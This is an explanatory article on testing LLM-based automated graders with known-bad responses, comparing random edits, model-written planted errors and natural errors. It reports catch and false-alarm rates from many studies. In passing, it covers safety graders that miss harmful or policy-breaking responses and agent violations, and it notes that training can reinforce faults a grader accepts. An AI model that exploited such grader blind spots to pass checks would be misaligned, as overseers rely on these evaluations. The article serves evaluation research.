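# Testing automated graders with errors that models write: hard negatives, random perturbations and what each shows

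## What automated graders do and how test cases for them are made

An automated grader is a program that assigns a verdict or a score to an AI model's response. Researchers also call these programs judges, verifiers or autograders, and in work on unsupported statements they usually call them detectors. Most graders today are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a grader receives the response along with written instructions on what counts as good, and generates its verdict as text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade, C is the context (chiefly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two into one input, and P is the language model that produces the evaluation E.

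An automated grader's evaluation can be a score on a scale, a yes-or-no verdict, a choice between two responses or a selection from a longer list. Yes-or-no verdicts are the easiest to test because each one is either right or wrong. A pass mark turns a score into a yes-or-no verdict.

Automated graders came into wide use because expert human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, and because older automatic measures depend on surface wording and miss much of the meaning. One such measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a reference translation.

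Graders are now used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. If the answers are free text, a grader decides which ones pass, and the share that pass becomes the model's score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that such estimates feed directly into capability assessments and release decisions. Graders also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader regularly accepts a fault, training can reinforce it.

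In safety tests, graders check whether a response gave harmful help or broke a policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, gives the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies. It also warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier reports, partly because the graders have changed since.

All these numbers depend on the grader being right, and they don't show when it is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the extreme case, in which a grader that calls every response correct gives every model a perfect score. Yet people seldom test graders systematically or publish the results next to the benchmark scores, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the usual check, agreement with human raters on a small sample,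 gives little assurance about what the grader will do when the wording, length or layout of the responses changes. Some failures are also hard to predict without testing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares graders with expert markers on students' mathematics, describes cases in which the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

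Testing a grader means giving it responses whose quality is already known. A negative is a test response that the grader should mark as bad. The catch rate is the share of bad responses that the grader marks as bad, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that it marks as bad.

These two quantities have several names in the literature, and the names can be confusing because some researchers use "positive" for a valid response and others use it for a violation. The same quantity can be called sensitivity in one paper and the true negative rate in another.

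A real example comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Two small language models wrote queries for business questions, for instance about sales net of refunds, and the researchers ran the queries on hundreds of test databases to see whether they computed what the business definition required. Of 144 pairings of a query with a definition, 104 were wrong, 33 gave the right result on every test database, and 7 stayed unresolved. The researchers then used the same two models as graders. With its original prompt, the model gemma-4-12b returned these verdicts:

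| | Query is wrong (104) | Query is good (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks it bad | 104 caught | 32 false alarms |
| Grader marks it good | 0 missed | 1 accepted |

The grader's catch rate, from the first column, is 104 out of 104, or 100%. Its false-alarm rate, from the second column, is 32 out of 33, or 97%, so it had very little ability to tell good from bad. A program that always prints "bad" would score 100% on both rates, which means a perfect catch rate alone doesn't show that a grader has any such ability.

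A grader that rejects nearly everything can score higher on plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, than one that raises almost no false alarms. The gemma grader, which rejected nearly everything, was right on 105 of the 137 resolved cases, or 77%. Zhu and colleagues also gave the other model, gpt-oss-20b, a stricter prompt that asked for a concrete counterexample before any rejection and supplied the query's result and the correct value on the current data. That grader caught 68 of the 104 wrong queries and raised one false alarm, so it was right on 100 of the 137 cases, or 73%.

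Collot and colleagues recommend a different summary, Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for any grader that always gives the same verdict. On the figures above, J is 0.03 for gemma and 0.62 for gpt-oss with the stricter prompt, which seems to describe the two graders much more accurately. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed errors and a percentage point of false alarms, but in a safety test a miss may do far more harm. Reporting both rates lets readers decide how to weigh them.

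Graders also make the opposite error and accept invalid work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models graded feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

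Graders on the same task can lean toward misses or toward false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests how well graders flag human-rights violations in model responses. The grader Fanar made roughly fourteen misses for every false alarm under one prompt, while ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses.

A grader's false-alarm rate is the share of all the good answers it saw that it wrongly flagged. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a calibration set of 234 cases, of which 148 (63%) were faithful answers that a working grader had wrongly flagged. The 63% is a share of the calibration set, not of all the good answers the grader saw, which presumably include many that it let through.

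### One wrong answer, three origins

A grader's catch rate can be measured only on responses that are truly bad, and capable models produce few of them. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) collected 983 labelled answers to one set of database questions and found only 73 wrong ones, short of the 100 they had set in advance as the minimum for a useful estimate. Human labelling is also slow. Jain and colleagues put the time needed to label feedback from five models at about 200 person-hours. These problems make it appealing to create bad responses deliberately.

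In a school problem, a train leaves at 14:40 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h, and the task is to find when it arrives. The table shows a correct solution and three wrong ones.

| Version | Text | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | The trip takes 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours, or 2 h 30 min. The train arrives at 17:10. | A model or a textbook |
| Random edit | The trip takes 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours, or 2 h 30 min. The train arrives at 19:10. | A script changed one digit of the correct solution |
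| Instructed error | The trip takes 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours, or 2 h 50 min. The train arrives at 17:30. | Somebody asked a model for a plausible wrong solution |
| Natural error | The trip takes 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours, or 2 h 50 min. The train arrives at 17:30. | A model tried to solve the problem, and a check against the answer key found the mistake |

The random edit produces a perturbed negative, a good response that a mechanical change has made bad. Other common edits delete a sentence or paste in the answer to another question. The script makes its change without using the solution's reasoning, so the last line no longer follows from the one before. The 17:30 solution is more coherent because its only error is reading the .5 in 2.5 hours as 50 minutes, and the arrival time follows correctly from that.

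A hard negative is a negative that resembles a good response so closely that it is difficult to reject. How a negative was made doesn't determine whether it is hard, since a script can make a subtle change by chance and a model's genuine attempt can be absurd.

The last two rows contain the same words, so a grader that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Their origin does affect how often such an error appears in a collection. In a set of instructed errors, the person who writes the prompt decides how many solutions confuse decimal hours with minutes, and can request a thousand of them. The number in a set of natural errors depends on how often the model makes this mistake on the problems it is given. A leading model in late 2026 probably almost never makes it on a problem this easy.

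Natural errors also tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model, and these may also be hard for a grader of similar ability. An instructed error can occur on any problem, including one that the grader could solve immediately. A grader's catch rate is an average over a collection, so it can differ greatly between two collections even if they share some items.

In both instructed errors and perturbed negatives, somebody put the error there on purpose. The term "planted error" covers both.

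### Belikova and Rykov on provenance

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort existing hallucination benchmarks in a similar way. A hallucination is a fluent statement that the available evidence does not support or that contradicts established facts. They use "provenance" to mean how the errors got into a benchmark, and they distinguish three kinds.

- Natural benchmarks collect what models write under the intended task and identify the errors afterwards. RAGTruth, a set of model answers based on retrieved documents, is one of their examples.
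- Semi-natural benchmarks keep genuine model errors but arrange the conditions so that errors become more likely. PsiloQA withholds the passage that a model would need to answer the question. HaluEval-Wild picks out real user queries that are likely to trigger failures.
- Synthetic benchmarks create the errors, or misleading evidence, directly. HADES perturbs source text, FAVA-Bench injects controlled factual errors, and HaluEval generates hallucinated responses and filters them.

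The train problem also has a semi-natural version, in which someone deletes the speed from the question. A model that still gives an arrival time has made its own error, but under a condition someone set up. A set of such errors is useful for stress tests, but it contains far more invented speeds than ordinary use would produce.

Belikova and Rykov's synthetic class groups HADES with HaluEval, and so random edits with errors that a model writes on request. This is reasonable for their purposes, since the procedure determines which errors occur in both cases. But people who plant errors disagree about whether mechanical edits or model-written errors make better tests, and the grouping doesn't address that.

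They also claim, more generally, that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. They write the score as S(d; B), where d is the detector and B the benchmark, and define it as the average value of the benchmark's metric over its examples. Because S depends on those examples, replacing natural errors with synthetic ones can change it even if d stays the same. Changing the label scheme or the unit of scoring (a whole response, a single claim or a stretch of text) can also change S. On this view, a claim such as "the grader catches 90% of errors" is incomplete unless it specifies which errors.

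Belikova and Rykov add that performance on synthetic data does not necessarily carry over to natural failures, because the data may contain traces of how people constructed it. They base this on an analysis of how the benchmarks were made. Their experiment examines how to score a detector that marks the location of an error, so it does not measure how much performance differs between synthetic and natural data. They also see drawbacks in natural data, whose errors are harder to control and can vary a great deal in rate and form from one model or setting to another.

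### Three positions

People who favour controlled perturbations think a test should change one known thing in a response, so that a wrong verdict points to a particular weakness in the grader. Dev and colleagues take a similar approach, rewriting a response so that its correct label flips while its topic and overall structure stay the same. They also make paraphrases and layout changes that should not change the verdict. But a language model writes their rewrites, so these are not clearly distinct from instructed errors.

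People who favour instructed errors hold that graders should be tested on fluent, plausible mistakes of chosen kinds, and that a model can write many of these on request. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write flawed answers, each with one of four types of error. They then had GPT-4o rate how subtle each flaw was, and regenerated any answer that scored below 4 out of 5, up to three times. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) goes further, arguing that answers a model has deliberately degraded can replace human judgment when researchers validate an evaluation metric, at least for question answering.

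People who favour natural errors argue that only the mistakes models make when asked for correct answers show how a grader will perform in use. Venkat and Anjali studied a confidence score used to decide whether to withhold a database system's answer. When they planted errors of the kinds its model-based checks are meant to detect, the score withheld 70–90% of the altered answers, compared with 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had produced itself. The comparison needs care because the score had already withheld a third or more of the answers they altered before they planted the errors.

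The main disagreement is over whether a grader that catches planted errors will also catch real ones, or at least whether the better of two graders on planted errors will also be better on real ones. A second is over how reliable the labels are. An edit can accidentally leave an answer correct, and a model can fail to make the mistake it was asked for, but the person or program that finds natural errors can also be wrong. The camps also disagree about whether planted errors carry signs of their origin that make them easier to catch, and how much it matters if the same model writes the errors and grades them. Finally, they disagree about what a catch rate on a deliberately difficult set implies for the error rate in ordinary use.

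## The case for controlled perturbations

People who favour controlled perturbations want to be certain that the altered solution in every test case is wrong, without solving the problem again. When a script changes the arrival time in the correct train solution from 17:10 to 19:10, the new version must be wrong because the train cannot arrive at two different times.

### What a rule-based edit offers

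A controlled edit determines the label, so people don't need to do most of the marking. This seems to work well where quality is a matter of fact. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), people who could not see the labels judged 200 cases, half meant to be valid and half invalid, and agreed with 98.0% of the labels. There are exceptions, such as a type of planted fault in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) that provably never affects the decision.

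Scripted edits also take little work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used five scripts that cut off the end of a response, shuffle its sentences, alter its numbers, delete names or repeat sentences as padding. The same scripts ran in four languages with no human annotation. A small open model then had to choose between each original and its damaged copy. When it picked one, it picked the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. These figures are rough because there were only ten original responses per language. Scripts can also fail outside the language they were designed for. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so it is unclear how well a script that looks for capitalised words finds names in those languages.

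I think many developers would say the best argument for edits is that they help with diagnosis, because each edited response can be compared with an original that differs from it in one known way. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk in which a fixed script handles every request correctly. Another program changes one step, for instance by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, and replays the rest of the run. This produced 300 faulty runs, with six types of fault, to compare with 100 clean ones.

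One grader saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For each of four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical for the matching clean runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty runs. This difference, which amounts to Youden's J on matched pairs, was zero for this grader.

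The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it rarely noticed when the agent's final reply contained an invented promise. The program used four such sentences, and the grader caught one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. From this, a developer knows to fix the check of the final reply. Natural errors seldom allow such a precise diagnosis, because there is usually no correct version of the same response for comparison.

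### Edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not

The modern form of these tests comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted ideas from software testing to language models. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, while a directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. One of the paper's directional tests added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, which should not make the measured sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test 34.6% of the time.

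For a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, edits that spoil a good response measure the catch rate, and harmless edits measure the false-alarm rate. Both are needed because a grader that always returns the same verdict passes every invariance test, which checks only that harmless edits leave the verdict unchanged.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven graders that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A model edited the claims, and three people decided which edits really changed a claim and which were harmless. The researchers set each grader's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the graders kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim broader or more confident. The best grader changed its verdict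 on 56.1% of those. The graders had the most trouble detecting the deletion of a hedge such as "may", which changed their verdicts only 21.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues present measuring graders' sensitivity as new, but *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had already measured both properties. Its benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers, 516 of which have changes that deserve no penalty. GPT-4-Turbo inserted 22 kinds of errors into the others, from misspellings to wrong formulas, and students vetted every one. Graders at the time missed more than half of the errors on average.

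One FBI result shows why both harmful and harmless edits are necessary. Llama-3-70B, with a correct answer for reference, gave perfect scores to no more than 5% of the faulty answers in any of the four task areas, but it also gave them to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. It withheld perfect scores from faulty answers more because it graded harshly than because it detected the errors.

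Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the grader is meant to assess. Untidy formatting should not affect a verdict on factual accuracy, but it may well affect one on professionalism. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) paired seven fixed types of edit with five grading criteria and found that the expected effect made sense in only 25 of the 35 pairings.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness, open-source software that Dev and colleagues released in March 2026, runs both kinds of test.

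1. The user supplies seed data, meaning responses from an existing benchmark, along with the grader and its scoring instructions. The software converts the data to a common format.
2. A language model rewrites each response in several ways. A label flip reverses the correct verdict. Format edits add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines. A paraphrase changes the wording but not the content, and two further rewrites make the response longer or shorter. The software also keeps exact duplicates, to see how much the grader varies when nothing has changed.
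3. Another model checks that each rewrite has the intended effect.
4. A person can accept, edit or reject each test case. This step is optional.
5. The grader marks the cases, and the software reports how often its verdict matched the expected one, with confidence intervals and costs.

Additional tests cover graders that score on a scale or judge agents. One uses responses written to fit each score on the scale, and others use records of an agent's actions, edited to break or satisfy the rules.

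Dev and colleagues tested four graders from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test for harmful responses, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

| Grader | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% |
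| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini both scored 81.3% on AgentHarm but had opposite weaknesses. Claude missed 5 of the 16 planted violations and raised 1 false alarm on 16 acceptable records. Gemini missed only 2 violations but raised 4 false alarms.

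Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format hurt graders more than changes of wording or meaning. The averages for each type of edit across the four graders only weakly support this.

| Change to the response | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicate) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Format (range over three edits) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
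| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

On Persuade, the graders did about as badly on untouched duplicates as on reformatted essays, so formatting cannot be the main cause of their poor performance. An edit isolates a cause only when the grader is reliable on the unedited response, and these graders were not reliable on Persuade. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced the graders' performance much more than formatting did. Only the HarmBench results fit the paper's conclusion reasonably well. The paper also infers that typos would disrupt graders more than changes in meaning, but its format edits altered only spacing and indentation.

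Dev and colleagues call their experiments preliminary in the conference abstract, partly because the samples are very small. They chose ten responses each from Persuade, HarmBench and FORTRESS. A grader that gets five of ten label flips right could have a true success rate between about 19% and 81%.

Some of the tests also took extra work to make. The reviewers accepted the rewrites for three benchmarks without changes, but on AgentHarm they had to edit 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered.

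### Typos, scanning errors and synonyms

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used edits that were closer to rule-based ones. They studied how the open model Qwen 2.5-72B grades short answers to school science questions, given a reference answer and a rubric (written criteria for each grade). On unaltered answers, its grades matched the dataset's correct-or-incorrect labels 76% of the time. The researchers then altered the students' answers with an off-the-shelf software library and kept the original labels.

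Added hyphens, odd characters and paraphrases made almost no difference to accuracy, or raised it slightly. Typos, the character mix-ups that scanning software makes, and randomly inserted filler words all lowered it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

The two synonym failures that the researchers examine do not show that the grader depends too much on exact wording. In one, the question was what happens when a student closes a switch, and the script changed the student's answer from "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off". The grader correctly marked the new answer wrong. In the other, the script reduced an answer about the hardness of topaz to near gibberish. Rejecting that answer was defensible, but the grader's reasoning was faulty because it relied on the student having named quartz, a word that appears nowhere in the answer.

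So the drop in accuracy combines the grader's mistakes with the script's, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each. Edits meant to be harmless need checking as much as edits meant to do damage. For *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes edits meant to preserve meaning, a separate model judged that the meaning had survived in 67% of cases on average. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with padding, because phrases such as "as is well known" look like filler but add a claim that isn't in the evidence.

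### What an easy test can establish

An obvious objection to random edits is that they do not resemble the mistakes that people or models make. Spelling-correction researchers had the same argument more than a decade ago. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, studied typing errors that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from". A program created test cases from Wikipedia articles by giving each word a 1 in 200 chance of turning into a similarly spelled word. Critics had objected that such errors can be unrealistically easy to find, that some kinds turn up too often or too rarely, and that others are impossible to correct because the altered sentence reads just as well.

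Wilcox-O'Hearn replies that an error is easy only relative to existing models, and that exposing failures on easy errors is a strength of the method. If a program misses them, its developers learn something important without waiting for a collection of real mistakes. Researchers can also generate unlimited artificial errors for any kind of text, and keep revising the rules to produce more of the errors that current models miss.

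This argument is a good defence of a test that graders fail, but a much weaker one of a test that they pass. In Wilcox-O'Hearn's own experiment, a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it could nearly always tell an original sentence from a copy with one random change. But the same model could not reliably find errors in whole texts, where any word might be wrong, without introducing many more.

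In the train problem, a grader can reject the randomly edited 19:10 version just by comparing the last line with the one before it, but that check would not help with the 17:30 version. Careful and superficial graders can both pass the random-edit test, so passing it does little to distinguish them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) makes the more general point that small, deliberate edits to test examples can show that a model is wrong near an example but not that it is right there, because nobody can label every possible variation.

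A failed test shows that a grader has a specific weakness, but not that it will also fail on everything a person would find harder. Errors that are easy for people to detect are not necessarily easy for graders. Mohammadi's step-checking grader caught every skipped eligibility check but missed a plainly invented sentence about a cancelled subscription.

A perturbation test can show by itself that a grader misses a certain kind of error, provided that somebody has confirmed the labels and that the grader accepts the unedited versions. It can also show that something irrelevant, such as spacing, sways the verdict, or whether a new prompt has fixed a known weakness. A high score supports only a claim about the edits in the test and the material they came from, not about how often the grader would miss real errors. Results on clean work are limited too. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs produced no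 false alarms, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and all of the runs came from one script.

Pass rates may not even put graders in the right order. Ludwick and Hsiao regenerated the harness's tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and gave them to 11 graders that judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Pass rates were similarly high for graders that differed substantially on FaithBench, a set of summaries with human labels. The rank correlation between pass rates and FaithBench results was 0.100, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In Ludwick and Hsiao's own system, a model designs edits for the particular criterion, and the rank correlation was 0.852. That covers one criterion and 11 graders, but it suggests that passing can be informative when the edits suit the grader's task. The researchers needed the human labels to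 find out which set of edits suited it.

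## The case for plausible errors written by a model on request

To choose between two graders, a developer needs test cases on which the graders disagree. Careful and superficial graders both reject the randomly edited train solution, but only a careful one rejects the fluent 17:30 version. People who favour instructed errors conclude that random edits test whether a grader notices damage, and that fluent errors are the ones that test whether it checks the content.

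Researchers who built graders for chatbot replies ran into this problem years ago. They often trained a grader to tell a good reply from one taken at random from another conversation. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) warns that such graders can rely on how closely a reply's content matches the conversation, since a random reply is usually about something else. In *Pneg* (2022), a system trained with random wrong replies to pick the right reply in a conversation scored 0.815 on a test where the wrong replies were also random, but only 0.316 on one where they were deliberately misleading.

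Rule-based edits can also produce nonsense, which a grader can reject without knowing what is true. *SugarCrepe* (2023), a test of whether models can match captions to images, uses wrong captions written by a language model instead of generated by rules. In a comparison of 100 captions with a replaced element, a human rater found the model's version more sensible in 29 cases and the rule-based version more sensible in 11, with ties in the other 60.

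### The usual pipeline

Most projects that plant fluent errors follow some version of this procedure.

1. Choose a question with a known correct answer, normally from an existing benchmark.
2. Name one type of error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition.
3. Have a model write a version of the answer that contains one error of that type and is otherwise fluent. The prompt may also rule out obvious clues. *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences* (2026), which uses such errors to train a grader of image comparisons, requires exactly one factual conflict, keeps the length within 20% of the original and bans giveaway words such as "ground truth".
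4. Have a model score how subtle the error is.
5. If the score is below a target, go back to step 3, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. Verify that the new answer is really wrong. This can't be taken for granted: in *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reactions, experts judged 33 of 289 reactions feasible that a program had generated to be infeasible.
7. Show the result to the grader, alone or next to the correct answer, and record the verdict.

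Some projects skip steps 4 and 5 and measure difficulty afterwards, from the graders' results. The procedure's main attraction is that it lets testers choose which errors the test contains. For some kinds of error, no labelled collection of natural examples exists. According to Li and colleagues, no benchmark of naturally occurring answer pairs marks which answers overclaim or leave out a condition, so they had to plant those errors to measure how well graders detect them.

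### Conditional Accuracy Profiles

Li and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, reports a grader's accuracy separately for each kind of error. Their main test set has 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a flawed answer to set against the correct one. There are 523 flawed answers of each type:

- an invented but believable claim;
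- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect;
- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one;
- an omission of an essential condition, such as a reason not to give a drug.

On GPT-4o's five-point subtlety scale, a score of 5 meant that only an expert would detect the error. After up to three regenerations, 431 items (20.6%) still scored below the target of 4. One of the researchers read all 431, confirmed that each contained its planted error, and kept them in the set. Leaving them out changed no grader's result by more than 2.4 percentage points.

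The graders saw both answers and had to choose the better one, so guessing would score 50%. The first four columns below give the percentage of correct choices on the main set, averaged over both answer orders. The last column gives overall accuracy on a harder set.

| Grader | Invented claim | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 76 |
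| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 | 51 |

Most scores on the main set are above 90%, which is surprising for errors that a model had screened for subtlety. The breakdown by type is still useful, because a single average would hide that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on omissions despite doing best or tying for best on three other types.

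For the harder set of 139 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and some true information to the flawed one. When the flawed answer omitted a condition, five of the seven graders chose correctly only 33–38% of the time, so they usually preferred the flawed answer. This result is hard to interpret because both answers now had faults, which a careful reader might weigh differently, and because there were only 30 such pairs. Li and colleagues note that the two best graders on these omissions, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, were among the weakest overall, but GPT-4o-mini scored 52%, about the same as guessing. The 523 omissions in the main set are much better evidence that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a grader detects omissions.

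#### Rated subtlety and actual difficulty

Li and colleagues say that rated subtlety predicts how difficult an item is for graders. They report a rank correlation of -0.115 between subtlety and accuracy, where -1 would mean that accuracy always fell as subtlety rose. Squaring the correlation shows that one ranking accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in the other. The correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but in a sample this large even a tiny relationship can be. The correlation gives a developer very little reason to expect that an item rated 5 will be harder for a grader than one rated 3.

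The ratings may be somewhat better than this figure suggests. Nearly four fifths of the items scored 4 or more and the graders got most items right, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. But the high accuracy shows that an item could pass the filter without being hard. When the correct answer came first, all seven graders chose it on 1,847 of the 2,092 items, or 88%, although that order may have helped graders that tend to favour the first answer.

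A second experiment casts more doubt on whether GPT-4o's subtlety ratings reflect how hard the errors are to detect. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items, with the same prompts and the same subtlety check by GPT-4o. The average rating hardly changed (3.88, against 3.82 for the original set), but every grader's accuracy fell, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40 points on invented claims.

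The ranking of the graders stayed similar for three of the four error types (rank correlations of 0.84 to 1.00), but not for omissions (0.25). So these tests seem more reliable for comparing graders than for measuring how many errors a grader catches. A score of 97% on invented claims depends partly on which model invented them. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing graders, allows for this by testing each of three graders on errors written by each of two models, while keeping the types of edit fixed.

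### Degrees of error and single faulty steps

A grader that scores answers on a scale should give lower marks to worse answers. Gatti Pinheiro tests this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with a tool, TruthEval. The tool extracts the facts in a correct answer, ranks them by importance and sets aside any that the question already reveals. A model then rewrites a growing share of the remaining facts to be plausible but false. This gives five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase (A0) to one in which 80% of the facts have changed (A4).

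For 20 questions, a human expert also wrote all five versions. Two evaluators who did not know which versions the expert had written found no meaningful difference in 85% of cases. This is decent evidence that the model can produce errors of a requested severity. The comparison doesn't test Gatti Pinheiro's further claim that the errors mimic real model failures, because the expert's errors were also deliberate.

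Gatti Pinheiro then ran several graders on 500 answers to 100 questions and measured how consistently their scores fell as the errors increased, using Kendall's tau, where -1 means the worse answer always scored lower. Llama 3.3 70B reached -0.86 when it rated answers directly and -0.94 as part of a system that splits an answer into separate claims and uses another model to check each one against the source.

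However, the test may favour such systems because they score the share of claims that the source supports, and TruthEval makes answers worse by raising the share of false facts. A high tau also doesn't show how many errors a grader catches, since a grader could rank all five versions correctly and still pass the one with the mildest error.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests process reward models, graders that score every step of reasoning, with errors planted inside longer solutions. GPT-4o altered correct mathematical solutions, using a different prompt for each of eight kinds of fault, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and redundant steps. A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions, which a grader should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, with an average of about 13 steps, two of them faulty. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems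 and approved more than 92% of the changes.

The best of the 25 models, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8 out of 100, while people scored 83.8. The category scores are again more informative than the total. One small open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 100 on the correct alternatives but only 52.6 overall, as expected from a grader that accepts nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open process reward model, scored 73.7 on steps that contradict established facts and 50.4 on redundant steps. But a redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong, so it is partly understandable that a grader trained only to judge correctness would accept one.

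### RankJudge and flaws in long conversations

If a grader sees a good response beside an edited copy, it can find the error just by looking for the difference. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having GPT-5.5 write two separate conversations about the same document. In one, the assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn. The mistake is one of seven types, such as inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain or forgetting an earlier instruction. In the other, the user creates the same kind of difficulty and the assistant handles it properly, so a grader can't identify the worse conversation just from the user's awkward question.

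GPT-5.5 first writes a plan for each conversation. Under the plan, the flawed turn must match the others in tone and length and must not contain phrases that signal the mistake. GPT-5.5 then checks that the plans are coherent, that the conversations follow them, and that the document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed, so GPT-5.5 rejected nearly a third of the pairs it had written.

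A grader gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. It is therefore much less likely to get credit by guessing than if it only had to choose between two answers.

Tang and colleagues don't ask a model how subtle each flaw is. They estimate difficulty from the graders' successes and failures, with a formula that gives every grader j a strength θ_j and every pair q a difficulty θ_q:

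P(grader j is right about pair q) = θ_j / (θ_j + θ_q)

They convert these values to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Among 21 graders, the ratings run from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the Elo formula, Gemini's odds of being right about any given pair are nearly 1,000 times those of gpt-oss-20b.

This is a sounder basis for calling an item hard than a model's judgement, but graders can also fail an item because its label is wrong. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest, so they removed the hardest 5% of pairs. They had already dropped 118 pairs on which the graders were all right or all wrong, because such pairs cannot help to rank the graders. The remaining pairs separate graders well, but accuracy on them is weak evidence of performance on the full set and even weaker evidence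 of performance in ordinary use.

### Claims that fail only in combination

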